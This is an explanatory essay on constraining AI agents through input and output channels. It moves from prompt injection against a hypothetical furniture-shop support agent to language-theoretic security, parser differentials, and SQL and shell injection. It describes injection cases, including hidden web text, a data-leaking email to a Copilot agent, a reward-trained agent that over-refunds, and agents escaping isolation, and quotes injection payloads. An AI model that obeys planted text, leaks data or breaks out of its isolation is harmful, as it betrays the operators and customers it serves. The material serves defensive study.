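# Can restricting an AI's input and output channels actually constrain it?

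## What it means to restrict an AI's channels

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. Companies now connect these models to inboxes, databases and payment systems, where a few words of output can move money or reveal a customer's address. Developers train the models to behave well, but training can't guarantee this, so they also restrict the connections. They screen the input, screen or simplify the output, and limit the effects the output can have.

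A channel is any route by which information or influence passes into or out of a model, including routes its designers didn't list. The unlisted routes matter most in practice, because a developer can only restrict a route that somebody has noticed.

### From tokens to actions

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a comma. Software converts everything the model has to read into one sequence of tokens. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, the software adds a token to the end, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the document the user asked about are all in the same sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that current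 models enforce no security boundary between those parts.

A sequence of tokens does nothing by itself. Developers therefore build agents, which are language models that take actions, such as sending mail or running code, by calling tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, describes the procedure, in which the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer describes each tool to the model, including the form its inputs must take. When the model outputs a request in that form, ordinary software reads the tool's name and inputs, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer sequence, and the loop continues until it produces an answer with no tool request.

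Ordinary code can always block an action after the model requests it and before it happens. For most tools, the developer's own application controls that step. But Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and a single API request can trigger several searches before the developer's application receives any result.

### A support agent and its channels

An online furniture shop might use an AI agent to handle its support inbox. The agent reads incoming email, looks up customer records, issues refunds and sends replies. Suppose a customer writes that an €80 lamp arrived broken. The shop's software adds its standing instructions to the email and gives the combined text to the model, which outputs a request to look up the order. The software fetches the record and adds it to that text. On the next pass, the model outputs a request to refund €80, and the software pays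 it. On the pass after that, the model writes an apology, and the software sends it.

| Channel | What passes through it | Who writes the content | What a bad message could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Text, inward | The shop | Misdirect every case, if the shop gets them wrong |
| Incoming email | Text, inward | Anyone who has the address | Carry orders that the shop never gave |
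| Record lookup | A request outward, a record inward | The model writes the request; the record mixes the shop's data with words that customers typed, such as delivery notes | Fetch a stranger's record, or bring in planted text |
| Refund | An order number and an amount, outward; a confirmation, inward | The model writes the request; the payment software writes the confirmation | Pay someone who is owed nothing |
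| Reply | Free text and an address, outward | The model | Carry private data to an outsider |

A careful reviewer would add rows for attachments, error messages, the logs that staff read, and any image that a reply causes the customer's mail program to load.

Very little of this input is trusted under the labels that *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls standard in the research literature. The developer's standing instructions are trusted, and what the agent's primary user types is trusted with some reservations. Everything else is untrusted, including email, files, stored memory and the results that tools return. The shop's agent works for the shop, so the customer's email is untrusted.

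A support agent is harder to secure than a personal assistant because its users may have a reason to attack it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner of an email assistant has nothing to gain by attacking it, since it acts with the owner's privileges. A customer who persuades a support agent can get a refund.

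The shop's agent also has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send messages out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) tells people to avoid this combination. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a simplified replica of a real customer-service agent, which the consultancy McKinsey had built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio platform and Microsoft had presented as an example. The replica accepted email from any sender and could query a customer database. When the researchers emailed it, it replied with dozens of customer records, with no employee involved. Microsoft fixed that particular vulnerability in April 2025.

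### Prompt injection

The emails that the Zenity researchers sent are a case of prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The attack was discovered a few months before it was named. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) recounts that the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. It became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an order to print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the prompt warned it at length that the passage might contain tricks.

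A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He also saw that it was a security problem, because developers were building products that joined their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. Within days, strangers got a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which replied to any mention of remote work, to publish its own instructions and make threats.

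In these early cases the attacker typed straight into the product. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker doesn't need access to the product. They planted text where a model would later read it, a method they called indirect prompt injection. It worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, including when the text was on a web page but hidden from human visitors. Their list of likely targets included assistants that read email, hold personal data and send email, much like the furniture shop's agent. They also noted that an agent that both reads and sends email could pass the hostile text on to other people's agents, as a computer worm does.

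The attacks have since become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that blunt commands on web pages have given way to attacks that resemble confidence tricks. It reproduces a 2025 email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring but led ChatGPT to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

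At the extreme, the attack contains no instruction. A customer who has already received an €80 refund might email the agent to say the money never came. The email is a lie, but it doesn't tell the agent to do anything, and an agent that pays again is doing its job based on false evidence. Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on the definition, but the shop loses €80 either way.

### Filters, narrow interfaces and limits on effects

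The shop can restrict its agent in three quite different ways.

One way to restrict a channel is to add a filter, which reads each message and decides whether to let it through. For example, a program might score each incoming email for signs of an attack, or scan each reply for other people's addresses. The channel stays as wide as before, so the restriction depends entirely on how well the filter judges each message. According to OpenAI, detecting the newer attacks is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to recognize one.

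Restricting a channel can mean limiting it to a small, fixed set of messages. Suppose a model can only choose among twelve replies written by staff. It cannot put a customer's record in a reply, although its choice of reply may reveal some information, and no one has to judge whether a given reply is dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such a support chatbot, which can send a link to the customer's last order or point to the right settings page, and do very little else. A chatbot restricted this way cannot handle requests that its designers did not foresee.

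Or it can leave the messages alone and limit their effects. OpenAI compares the AI to a human support worker. An employer expects customers to fool its staff sometimes, so it uses ordinary software to cap the refunds any one customer can get. The furniture shop's payment software might block any refund that exceeds the price paid or goes to a card other than the original one. The lookup tool might return only the records of the person who wrote in.

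The filter probably passes the lying customer's email, because it reads like any other complaint. Restricting the refund tool to "refund this order" or "do not refund" doesn't help either, because the model still picks the wrong one. The payment software does refuse the refund, because its records show that the order has already been refunded. But it can only catch lies that its records contradict. If the customer had instead claimed that an intact lamp was broken, the refund would have gone through, and the rule would only have limited the loss to €80.

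Channel restrictions overlap somewhat with limits on effects. A refund tool that cannot express an amount above €100 has both a narrow interface and a cap. A workable test is to count a rule as a channel restriction if someone could apply it by looking at the message alone. "Never above €100" passes this test, but "never more than this customer paid" is a limit on effects because it depends on facts outside the message.

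### An outsider's text, or the model itself

So far the trouble has come from outside, from someone who writes text that the model reads. It can also start with the model. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, lists indirect prompt injection and then, separately, the danger from models that nobody has tampered with but that "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". (The notice also lists backdoors, which somebody plants in a model on purpose. Those put an outsider's aim into the model's own behaviour.)

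Suppose the shop's agent was trained with rewards for high customer ratings and learned to refund anyone who sounds annoyed. An input filter wouldn't help, and neither would accepting email only from verified customers, because the emails are all honest and there is no hostile message to block. The cap on refunds works as well as before, because the payment software checks the amount regardless of why the model requested it.

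Some more elaborate defences also work mainly against either outside attackers or the model itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. If the shop's staff tell such an agent to refund last week's failed deliveries, no email it reads while doing so can add another kind of action to the list. But the model writes the list, so a model with aims of its own can include a harmful step from the start. Erasing the agent's memory after every email, by contrast, hinders a model that is pursuing a goal over weeks but does little to stop a fraudster who needs only one reply.

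The two adversaries also start with different access. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes an outside attacker who knows the whole design, including the defence, and can revise the attack until it works. This attacker has to get in through text, and controls neither the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) nor the software that enforces the rules. A misaligned model already receives every record that the tools return and writes every request.

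*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) offers one answer to both. Developers should treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program, and enforce the rules outside it. This position is persuasive to the extent that the enforcement covers the channels the model can use, and covering them all is difficult. The same paper cites an incident in which agents in internal evaluations, running with some of their safeguards reduced, used shared infrastructure as a channel around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

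### Three claims to test

The claim that a restriction constrains an AI is too vague to check. It can mean that hostile instructions cannot take over the model, that secrets cannot leave the system, or that harmful actions cannot happen. A system can satisfy one of these claims and fail another, and each needs its own kind of test.

Takeover concerns the model's behaviour, so testers measure it by feeding the model hostile text and recording the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted. The rate applies only to the attacks tried. OpenAI's figure of one half comes from one email and one user request, and a better-written email might succeed more often. Few specialists expect the rate to reach zero. OpenAI calls prompt injection "an open challenge" for agents, and *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026)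 argues that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden transfer of data looks legitimate, unless the defender's rules are so strict that they also block legitimate transfers. The claim also has little bearing on a misaligned model, which can misbehave without being taken over.

A stricter test for secrets is to change one customer's record, keep everything else the same, and check whether anything an outsider can observe changes. If something does, information is getting out, even if the reply looks harmless. The shop has to define who counts as an outsider, because the agent's job is to tell customers about their own orders. The shop wants to ensure that one customer's record never affects what another customer receives.

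Harmful actions are the easiest of the three to test without the model. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection does as much damage as giving the attacker the tools directly. A tester can replace the model with a hostile person who chooses every lookup, refund and reply, and see what the remaining software allows. The result also applies to a misaligned model, at least for the channels tested.

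It is hard to specify which actions are harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action. The furniture shop cannot meet this standard, because its agent is supposed to issue refunds in response to customers' emails. The shop has to use weaker rules, such as refunding no more than the price paid and never refunding the same order twice, but an agent could follow both and still refund every order the shop has ever taken.

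## Input checking as the recognition of a language

The furniture shop's payment software can check each refund request because it has a fixed form consisting of an order number and an amount, but nobody has defined the form of an honest email. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a theory of which inputs a program can check and what a successful check guarantees. It grew out of work on network software, long before language models were connected to inboxes.

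In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) try to explain why some protocols keep producing security holes however many their programmers patch. They blame designers who make valid input too complicated to check, and programmers who then check it piecemeal. They propose defining the valid inputs as a formal language, a precisely defined set of strings, and putting a recogniser in front of the rest of the program. The recogniser determines whether a string belongs to the set, and the rest of the program acts only on strings that do.

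### Input as a program

The theory rests on an unusual view, stated on LangSec's 2026 workshop page, that "any software that processes inputs is, in fact, an interpreter." An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions written in some language, as the Python interpreter carries out Python. A photo viewer or a mail server is also an interpreter in this sense, and differs from Python's mostly in how many instructions are available.

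In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien describes a toy server that stores secrets. Each message contains a password and a secret, both numbers. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. Otherwise, it prints the secret already stored with that password and deletes the stored pair. Dullien writes that "sending input is the same thing as programming," because the sender chooses which of these operations run, in what order and on which numbers.

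The server's developer regards the code as the program and the messages as data. An attacker can't change the code but can choose the messages, so the attacker regards the messages as the program. Dullien adds that there is no mathematical distinction between the two views. Messages acting as a program are harmless as long as they can trigger only the instructions "store" and "fetch".

### The Chomsky hierarchy

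How hard an input is to check depends on the language it belongs to. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted languages by the kind of grammar, or set of rules, that generates them. Each of his classes has a matching kind of machine that can recognise its languages. The table below also includes the deterministic context-free languages and the decidable languages, which later theorists separated out. Each class in the table contains all the classes above it.

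| Class | What a recogniser needs | Example | Can a program always decide membership? | Can a program always decide whether two definitions give the same language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Order numbers made of two letters and six digits | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | States and a stack | Brackets nested to any depth | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free | States, a stack, and the ability to try alternatives | Even-length palindromes, such as "abba" | Yes | No |
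| Context-sensitive | Working memory in proportion to the input | Equal runs of three letters, such as "aabbcc" | Yes | No |
| Decidable | Any amount of memory, but it always finishes | True statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication | Yes | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Any amount of memory, and it may never finish | Computer programs that eventually stop | No | No |

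A recogniser for a regular language moves from one state to another as it reads each character, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the input. Its current state is its only memory. Programmers usually write such a recogniser as a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes inputs such as "two letters, then six digits".

No recogniser of this kind can check that brackets match if there is no limit on how deeply they can be nested. For example, if a recogniser has ten states, there are eleven possible inputs of zero to ten opening brackets, so at least two of them, say four brackets and seven, must leave it in the same state. It then treats whatever follows them identically. If it correctly accepts four opening brackets followed by four closing ones, it also wrongly accepts seven followed by four. Adding states raises the depth at which this happens but does not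 prevent it.

A machine can check that brackets match by using a stack, a memory in which it can add or remove items only at the top. It adds a mark for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. This method fails for strings like "aabbcc", where each letter must appear the same number of times, because checking the b's against the a's empties the stack and leaves nothing to check the c's against.

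Programmers do use the wrong machine. According to the LangSec workshop page, much of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs inside someone else's web page, happens because people check HTML with regular expressions even though HTML allows nesting. Many programming languages have extended regular expressions beyond the mathematical kind, and some of these can match nested brackets. A format can also avoid the problem by limiting the depth of nesting. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026) shows that brackets with a maximum depth form a regular language. If a format allows five levels, six states can count the depth and a seventh can reject.

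To recognise a palindrome, a machine could store the first half of the string on a stack and compare it with the second. But it reads from left to right and can't tell where the middle is, so it has to try several possible midpoints. Sassaman and colleagues equate unambiguous grammars with deterministic ones, and palindromes are a counterexample. Their grammar is unambiguous because each palindrome has only one correct analysis, yet no deterministic stack machine recognises them. The error matters to anyone relying on the last column of the table, where the answer is "yes" only for languages up to and including the deterministic ones.

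The hierarchy is also a rough guide to real formats. Many of them give the length of a field before the field itself, as in "3aaa". No context-free grammar can express this, so the traditional hierarchy places it among the context-sensitive languages, for which the general method of recognition can take exponential time, even though any programmer can handle it with a counter. Lucas and colleagues describe the calc-regular languages, a class from 2017 that covers length fields and can be recognized in time proportional to the length of the input. They map how more than a dozen such classes relate to one another, though several of the relationships are still unknown. They classify web addresses as regular, and JSON, a common format for passing structured data between programs, as context-free but not regular, because its lists can contain other lists. PDF falls outside every class they consider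 except the one that requires a full Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

### What a program can decide

A question is decidable if some program answers it correctly in every case and always finishes. Membership, the question of whether a given string belongs to a given language, is decidable for every class in the table except the last. The table's example for that class is the set of programs that eventually stop. A recogniser for this set could run whatever program it receives and answer "yes" when the program stops, but it would run forever on a program that never stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide membership in this set. Textbooks call a program like this one a recogniser and reserve the name "decider" for one that always answers. A security check has to be a decider, because otherwise an attacker can send it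 an input that makes it run forever.

Input can be checked even when its language is powerful enough to express any computation. Sassaman and colleagues argue that recognising the database language SQL became undecidable once it gained a recursion feature and could express any computation. But databases routinely recognise SQL and reject queries that contain typing errors. The same group's technical report, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), notes that PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all parse their queries with deterministic context-free grammars.

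Checking a string's form is a different problem from predicting what happens when a computer runs it. Python can express any computation, yet the Python interpreter finds a missing bracket at once. No program can decide whether an arbitrary Python script will finish, or whether it will ever delete a file. Lucas and colleagues make this distinction for PDF files, which can contain JavaScript. A program can check whether a PDF is valid if "valid" means that its script has correct syntax, but no program can do so in every case if "valid" means that the script runs without error.

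LangSec's home page, *The Tower of Babel*, warns that for some languages no amount of checking code or testing will be enough. This warning applies when the definition of valid input includes how the input behaves. Even then, a useful check may exist. It can reject every script that it fails to prove harmless, though it will also reject some harmless ones.

Two definitions are equivalent if they accept exactly the same strings, a question that comes up whenever two programs read the same message. Equivalence is decidable for regular and deterministic context-free languages but undecidable for context-free grammars in general. Someone may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree, but no single method works for every pair.

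The difficulty favours the attacker, who needs only one string on which the two parsers disagree. If such a string exists, the attacker will eventually find it by trying one string after another on both parsers. The defender needs to show that no such string exists, and this search can't show that because it never ends when there is none.

Two parsers that accept the same strings aren't necessarily safe, either. A parser also divides a string into parts and gives each part a role, and two parsers can divide the same string differently. Requiring the same structures is stricter than requiring the same strings, but it is sometimes easier to check. Lucas and colleagues report that a program can decide whether two context-free grammars produce the same structures, although it can't decide in general whether they accept the same strings.

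These results all assume inputs of unlimited length. Most real formats cap the length, so in principle one could list every valid message in a lookup table and use it to answer any question about them. But as Lucas and colleagues point out, the table would have more entries than the universe has atoms. In practice, undecidability is a sign that a format is too complicated for anyone to analyse thoroughly.

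### Weird machines

Dullien's paper explains what an attacker gains when something goes wrong inside a program. It starts with the machine the developer intended to build, which has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For the toy server, a state is a collection of up to 5,000 stored pairs. The real computer has far more states, and the code makes it imitate the intended machine.

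Some of the computer's states correspond to a state the developer intended. Others occur briefly during an operation, such as when the server has written the password but not yet the secret, and always lead back to an intended state. The rest correspond to nothing the developer had in mind, and Dullien calls them weird states.

A programming error or faulty hardware can put the computer into a weird state. The program then keeps applying its normal operations to memory that no longer has the layout the developer planned, and the attacker's next messages still select which operations run. The result is a weird machine, the unintended computation that crafted input can make a program perform. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for this machine that breaks one of the system's security rules. The toy server's rule is that nobody can get a stranger's secret with better odds than by guessing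 the password, about one in four billion per attempt.

Dullien wrote the server in two ways and gave an imaginary attacker the power to pause it at any moment and flip one bit of its main memory. One version keeps its pairs in a linked list, in which each entry includes the memory address of the next. By flipping a bit in one address, the attacker makes the server start reading an entry one position too late. The server then treats a number that the attacker stored earlier as a password. When it deletes this false entry, it overwrites the victim's password with an address that the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that address as the password and receives the victim's secret. Apart from the flipped bit, the server runs its code as written throughout.

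The other version keeps the pairs in a plain row of memory cells, with no addresses to corrupt. Dullien proves that this version is safe against the same attacker. An attacker who cannot flip a bit could achieve anything this attacker can with at most 10,000 extra steps, which is negligible compared with four billion possible passwords.

Both servers accept exactly the same messages, so a perfect recogniser for one would also be perfect for the other. The input language therefore can't explain why an attacker can compromise only one of them. Dullien returned to the point in a blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, where he complains that researchers measure how much computation an attacker can perform when they should ask which states the attacker can reach. His objection qualifies LangSec, whose proponents treat computing power as central.

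Recognition still matters, because malformed input is one of the most common ways into a weird state. In *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) discuss Ripple20, a group of flaws in network software that runs on hundreds of millions of devices. In one of them, the software reserved memory based on a length stated in an incoming record, then copied a longer name from the same record into that memory. A parser that compared the two lengths would have rejected the record before it could do harm.

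### Two parsers and one certificate

A parser differential occurs when two components read the same message differently. The classic example involves X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. Each certificate contains the site's name and the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls that name.

Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, examined how hard it is to validate the names in certificate requests. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* describes one of the resulting attacks. The attacker requests a certificate for a name made up of a famous site's address, then a null character (a byte with the value zero), then a domain that the attacker owns. The authority's software takes the length of the name from a separate field, so it treats the null as one more character and reads the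 name as ending in the attacker's domain. Because the attacker owns that domain, the authority signs the certificate.

The browser's software follows another convention, common in C programs, in which a null character marks the end of a string. It therefore stops at the null and reads only the famous site's address. The attacker can then pass off their server as that site with a genuine signature, without breaking any cryptography.

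In a related case, Sassaman and colleagues put several names in one certificate. The widely used OpenSSL library returned only the first name. Internet Explorer also accepted the certificate for two banks listed later, and Firefox accepted it for every site on the web because the last name was a wildcard.

The parsers disagreed because the specification of the underlying encoding, ASN.1, didn't lend itself to generating a parser automatically, so programmers wrote parsers by hand and each made slightly different choices. The researchers found the flaws by giving two parsers the same input, writing out the structure each one produced, and looking for differences. Another researcher, Moxie Marlinspike, found the null-character flaw independently, but comparing parsers revealed whole groups of flaws at once.

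Similar flaws later appeared outside certificates. According to Ali and colleagues, Apple's phone software in 2020 contained at least four parsers for the format in which apps list their permissions. These parsers interpreted malformed comment markers differently. An app could therefore gain access Apple had never granted by listing a permission that one parser skipped as a comment and another treated as real.

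Security monitors have the same weakness. A monitor that watches the traffic to a computer has to interpret that traffic exactly as the computer does, and in 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that attackers could make the two extract entirely different content from it. The technical report argues that adding a monitor to a program whose input is too complex to check replaces one undecidable problem with another, because someone now has to show that the monitor and the program interpret input the same way. A filter in front of a language model also has to interpret input as the model does, and a model's interpretation is far less predictable than a conventional program's.

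### Strict and liberal parsers

The practical advice is therefore to use the weakest input language that does the job. If messages never need nesting, the format shouldn't allow it. Sassaman and colleagues regard computing power as a privilege, like permission to read a file, which a designer should grant only when needed. For example, if the certificate authorities had accepted only names made of letters, digits, hyphens and dots, which form a regular language, they would have rejected the request with the null character.

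A program should also finish recognising an input before it acts on any part of it. LangSec's page of slogans calls the usual alternative a "shotgun parser", in which the checks are scattered through the program and mixed with the code that processes the input. Suppose the furniture shop's software receives refunds in batches and pays each one as soon as it reads that line. If the tenth line is malformed, the software will have sent nine payments before it rejects the batch.

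When two programs exchange messages, their parsers should be equivalent. The most direct way to achieve this is to generate both from one grammar, as Ali and colleagues recommend. A simple language also helps, because equivalence is decidable only for the simpler classes of language in the hierarchy.

This goes against one of the internet's oldest conventions. In the specification of TCP, one of the network's basic protocols, Jon Postel advised programmers to make their own software follow the rules strictly, but to be "liberal in what you accept from others." The advice helped the early internet grow, because programs could communicate despite small mistakes in each other's messages. But accepting a malformed message means guessing what it meant, and different programmers guess differently. The technical report gives the example of a web address that supplies the same parameter twice. The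 standard doesn't specify which value to use, so servers differ, and attackers have exploited the difference to get past filters.

Sassaman and colleagues accept that Postel's rule makes it as easy as possible for systems to work together, but object that it sacrifices consistent parsing to do so. They are right about the security, but strict parsing puts whoever adopts it first at a disadvantage. A browser that rejects malformed pages looks broken to its users if every other browser displays them.

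### When valid input does harm

Even LangSec's proponents don't present it as a complete defence. Sassaman and colleagues write that a correct parser "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable", although it greatly reduces what an attacker can reach.

Ali and colleagues reviewed ten vulnerabilities from the summer of 2020, several of which involved valid input. In one, a photograph set as wallpaper sent some Android phones into an endless cycle of restarts. The file was correctly formatted, but converting the colour of one of its pixels produced a number too large for the code that handled it. To prevent this, the developers had to repair the code or narrow the definition of a valid image, and they could do neither until they knew about the error. Ali and colleagues warn that LangSec can prevent many other kinds of memory error only when invalid input triggers them. They also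 report that developers had hardly adopted the approach, and that nobody had studied whether its tools were easy enough to use.

A system can also be insecure even when each of its parts works correctly. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) applies the idea of weird machines to platforms that chain AI models and other services together. Two stages can each process their own input correctly and still create a weird machine when one feeds the other, because the second treats text that has passed through the first as trusted.

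The lying customer is a simpler problem than any of these. "Refund order 4417, €80" is a valid sentence in the language of refund requests. The payment software recognises it completely before acting and interprets it as the agent intended, and no component enters a weird state. But if the lamp arrived intact, the shop has still lost €80. Recognition establishes that a request is well formed, but the shop also needs to know whether the customer deserves the money. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* assigns the first task to the parser and the second to the program's logic, which has to decide whether the request is permissible in the program's current state.

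The incoming email is even harder to check. A recogniser can and should check its headers, its length and the format of its attachments. But the body is ordinary language, so the recogniser would accept an honest complaint, a lie or an order to the agent. Under the LangSec approach, the shop would replace the free text with something simpler, such as a form with an order number and a choice of five complaints. If the form had no comment box, it would shut out planted orders, but a customer could still lie by selecting "arrived broken" for an intact lamp.

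*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) describes the same dilemma in attacks that misuse a computer's legitimate administrative tools. Each tool works as its makers intended, and the attacker only combines them. Removing a tool stops the attack but also takes the tool away from people who need it for their work.

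## What SQL and command injection show after thirty years

SQL injection is another attack in which valid input does harm. The attacker's text turns one database query into another, which the database accepts as well-formed SQL. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and programmers still write vulnerable programs even though they have had a reliable defence for more than twenty years.

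### A query built from a stranger's text

Suppose the furniture shop has a web page where customers type their surname to see what they ordered. (A real shop would ask for more than a surname.) For a customer called Lee, the page's software sends the database this SQL query:

`SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Lee'`

The query requests the item from every order with the surname Lee. The database uses the quotation marks to find where the surname starts and ends. The software builds the query by concatenation, which means joining strings end to end. It takes a fixed opening, then adds whatever the customer typed and a closing quotation mark.

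A customer called O'Brien gets an error message, because the database takes the apostrophe for the closing quotation mark and can't make sense of the letters after it. A visitor can use the same weakness deliberately. The usual textbook example is to type `x' OR 'a'='a` as the surname, which produces this query:

`SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

The altered query adds a second condition to the programmer's original one, joined by "or". The second condition is true for every record because the letter a always equals itself, so the database returns every order the shop has taken. In more serious cases, as David C notes, an attacker can alter the whole database or run code on the machine that hosts it.

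### Blocking, escaping and parameterised queries

The most obvious defence is to block bad strings. Rejecting any surname that contains "or" stops the textbook attack, but it also rejects Taylor. SQL has other ways to write a condition that is always true, and the list of blocked strings has to cover all of them. Blocking apostrophes is stricter, but it rejects O'Brien. It also doesn't protect a query that looks up an order number, because numbers in SQL don't need quotation marks, so an attacker can add a condition without typing an apostrophe.

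Escaping keeps the special character but marks it as ordinary text. Inside a quoted string, SQL reads two apostrophes in a row as one apostrophe that belongs to the text. The software therefore doubles every apostrophe before it builds the query, and O'Brien becomes `'O''Brien'`. The database then treats the textbook attack as a surname, which matches no order. This works as long as the programmer escapes the value in every query and puts it inside quotation marks. The code that escapes the text and the program that later reads it must also treat the same bytes as an apostrophe.

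A parameterised query fixes the structure of the query before any untrusted value arrives. The software first sends the database a template with a gap in it:

`SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses the template first, which fixes the query's structure as one condition comparing the surname with a value supplied later. The software then sends the value separately. The database doesn't parse the value as SQL, so an apostrophe in it is just a character to compare. Some libraries only imitate this. They escape the value and insert it into the SQL text themselves, so the protection is only as good as the escaping.

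| What the visitor types | Plain concatenation | Blocking "or" | Escaping apostrophes | Parameterised query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Lee's orders | Lee's orders | Lee's orders | Lee's orders |
| Taylor | Taylor's orders | Rejected | Taylor's orders | Taylor's orders |
| O'Brien | Error | Error | O'Brien's orders | O'Brien's orders |
| The textbook attack | Every order | Rejected | No match | No match |
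| The same attack, reworded to avoid "or" | Every order | Every order | No match | No match |

Escaping and parameterised queries give the same results in the table, but they fail differently. If a programmer forgets to escape one value, the query still looks normal and works in testing. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, calls attempts to clean up input "brittle" and hard to enforce at scale, and recommends parameterised queries instead.

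Parameterised queries don't prevent every injection, because a parameter can stand for a value but not for a column name. A page that lets visitors choose which column to sort by still has to put their choice into the text of the query. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists a critical case from February 2026 in the business software FacturaScripts, with the injection in the part of the query that sets the sort order. Programmers can prevent this with a narrow interface that accepts only column names from a fixed list.

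Parameterising a query also protects only that query. If the shop safely stores a surname containing malicious SQL and a monthly report later pastes it into another query, the attack works then.

### Shell commands

Command injection is the same mistake with a different interpreter. A shell is a program that reads lines of text and runs the commands in them. Suppose the shop's software shrinks each photo of a damaged lamp by passing the shell a line such as `resize lamp.jpg`. A customer could name the photo `lamp.jpg; date`. The shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command, so it would shrink the photo and then run `date`, which prints today's date. An attacker could put a more damaging command after the semicolon.

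Blocking and escaping work for shell commands as they do for SQL, but less well, because a shell gives special meaning to many more characters, including quotation marks, dollar signs and line breaks. Different shells also have different rules.

The counterpart of a parameterised query is to run the program without a shell. The software gives the operating system the program's name and a list of separate arguments, here `resize` and `lamp.jpg; date`. Because no shell interprets the semicolon, the program looks for a photo named `lamp.jpg; date`. But many programs treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option, so a file name can sometimes change what the program does even without a shell.

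### When the parsers disagree

Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) describes a parser differential that defeated escaping in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. PostgreSQL provides functions that programmers use to escape text, and a tool called psql that runs queries from the command line. The functions and psql handled byte sequences that are invalid in UTF-8, the usual text encoding, differently. As a result, an attacker's text could still break out of its quotation marks when psql read it, even after the functions had escaped it. Because psql can also run shell commands, the attacker could then run any program on the machine.

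Rapid7, a security company, found the PostgreSQL flaw while studying attacks on BeyondTrust's remote-support software. In every scenario its researchers tested, an attacker also needed this flaw to run code through BeyondTrust's product. BeyondTrust's December 2024 patch blocked the whole attack, but the flaw stayed in PostgreSQL until February 2025. According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), the escaping functions are vulnerable only when an application uses their results to build input for psql. An application that sends parameterised queries straight to the database has no escaped text for psql to misread.

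Separate arguments can fail for a similar reason. A Windows program receives its arguments as one string, so a programming language that offers a list of separate arguments has to join them, with escaping that lets the receiving program split them up again. *BatBadBut* (RyotaK, 2024) found that this goes wrong with batch files, which are scripts of Windows commands. Windows runs them through its command shell, cmd.exe, even if the programmer never asked for a shell. Most languages put a backslash before a quotation mark to mark it as ordinary text, but cmd.exe doesn't read the backslash that way, so it can end the quoted part early and run what follows as a command.

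A programmer could write vulnerable code without knowing that it would run a batch file. If the code calls `resize` without the file extension, Windows may run a batch file with that name.

Escaping correctly for cmd.exe turned out to be hard, partly because it replaces variable names with their values before any other parsing, even inside quotation marks. When RyotaK published the flaw, Haskell, Node.js, PHP and Rust had patches. The maintainers of Erlang, Go, Python and Ruby had chosen to change their documentation, and Java's had decided not to fix the flaw. Where a language has no patch, CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, tells developers to do the escaping themselves, although passing arguments separately was supposed to spare them that work.

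Rust's developers found no escaping method that was correct in every case. According to their notice in Tenable's *CVE-2024-24576*, Rust now returns an error when it can't escape an argument safely, so it may reject some harmless arguments. LangSec likewise recommends rejecting input that a program can't interpret with certainty.

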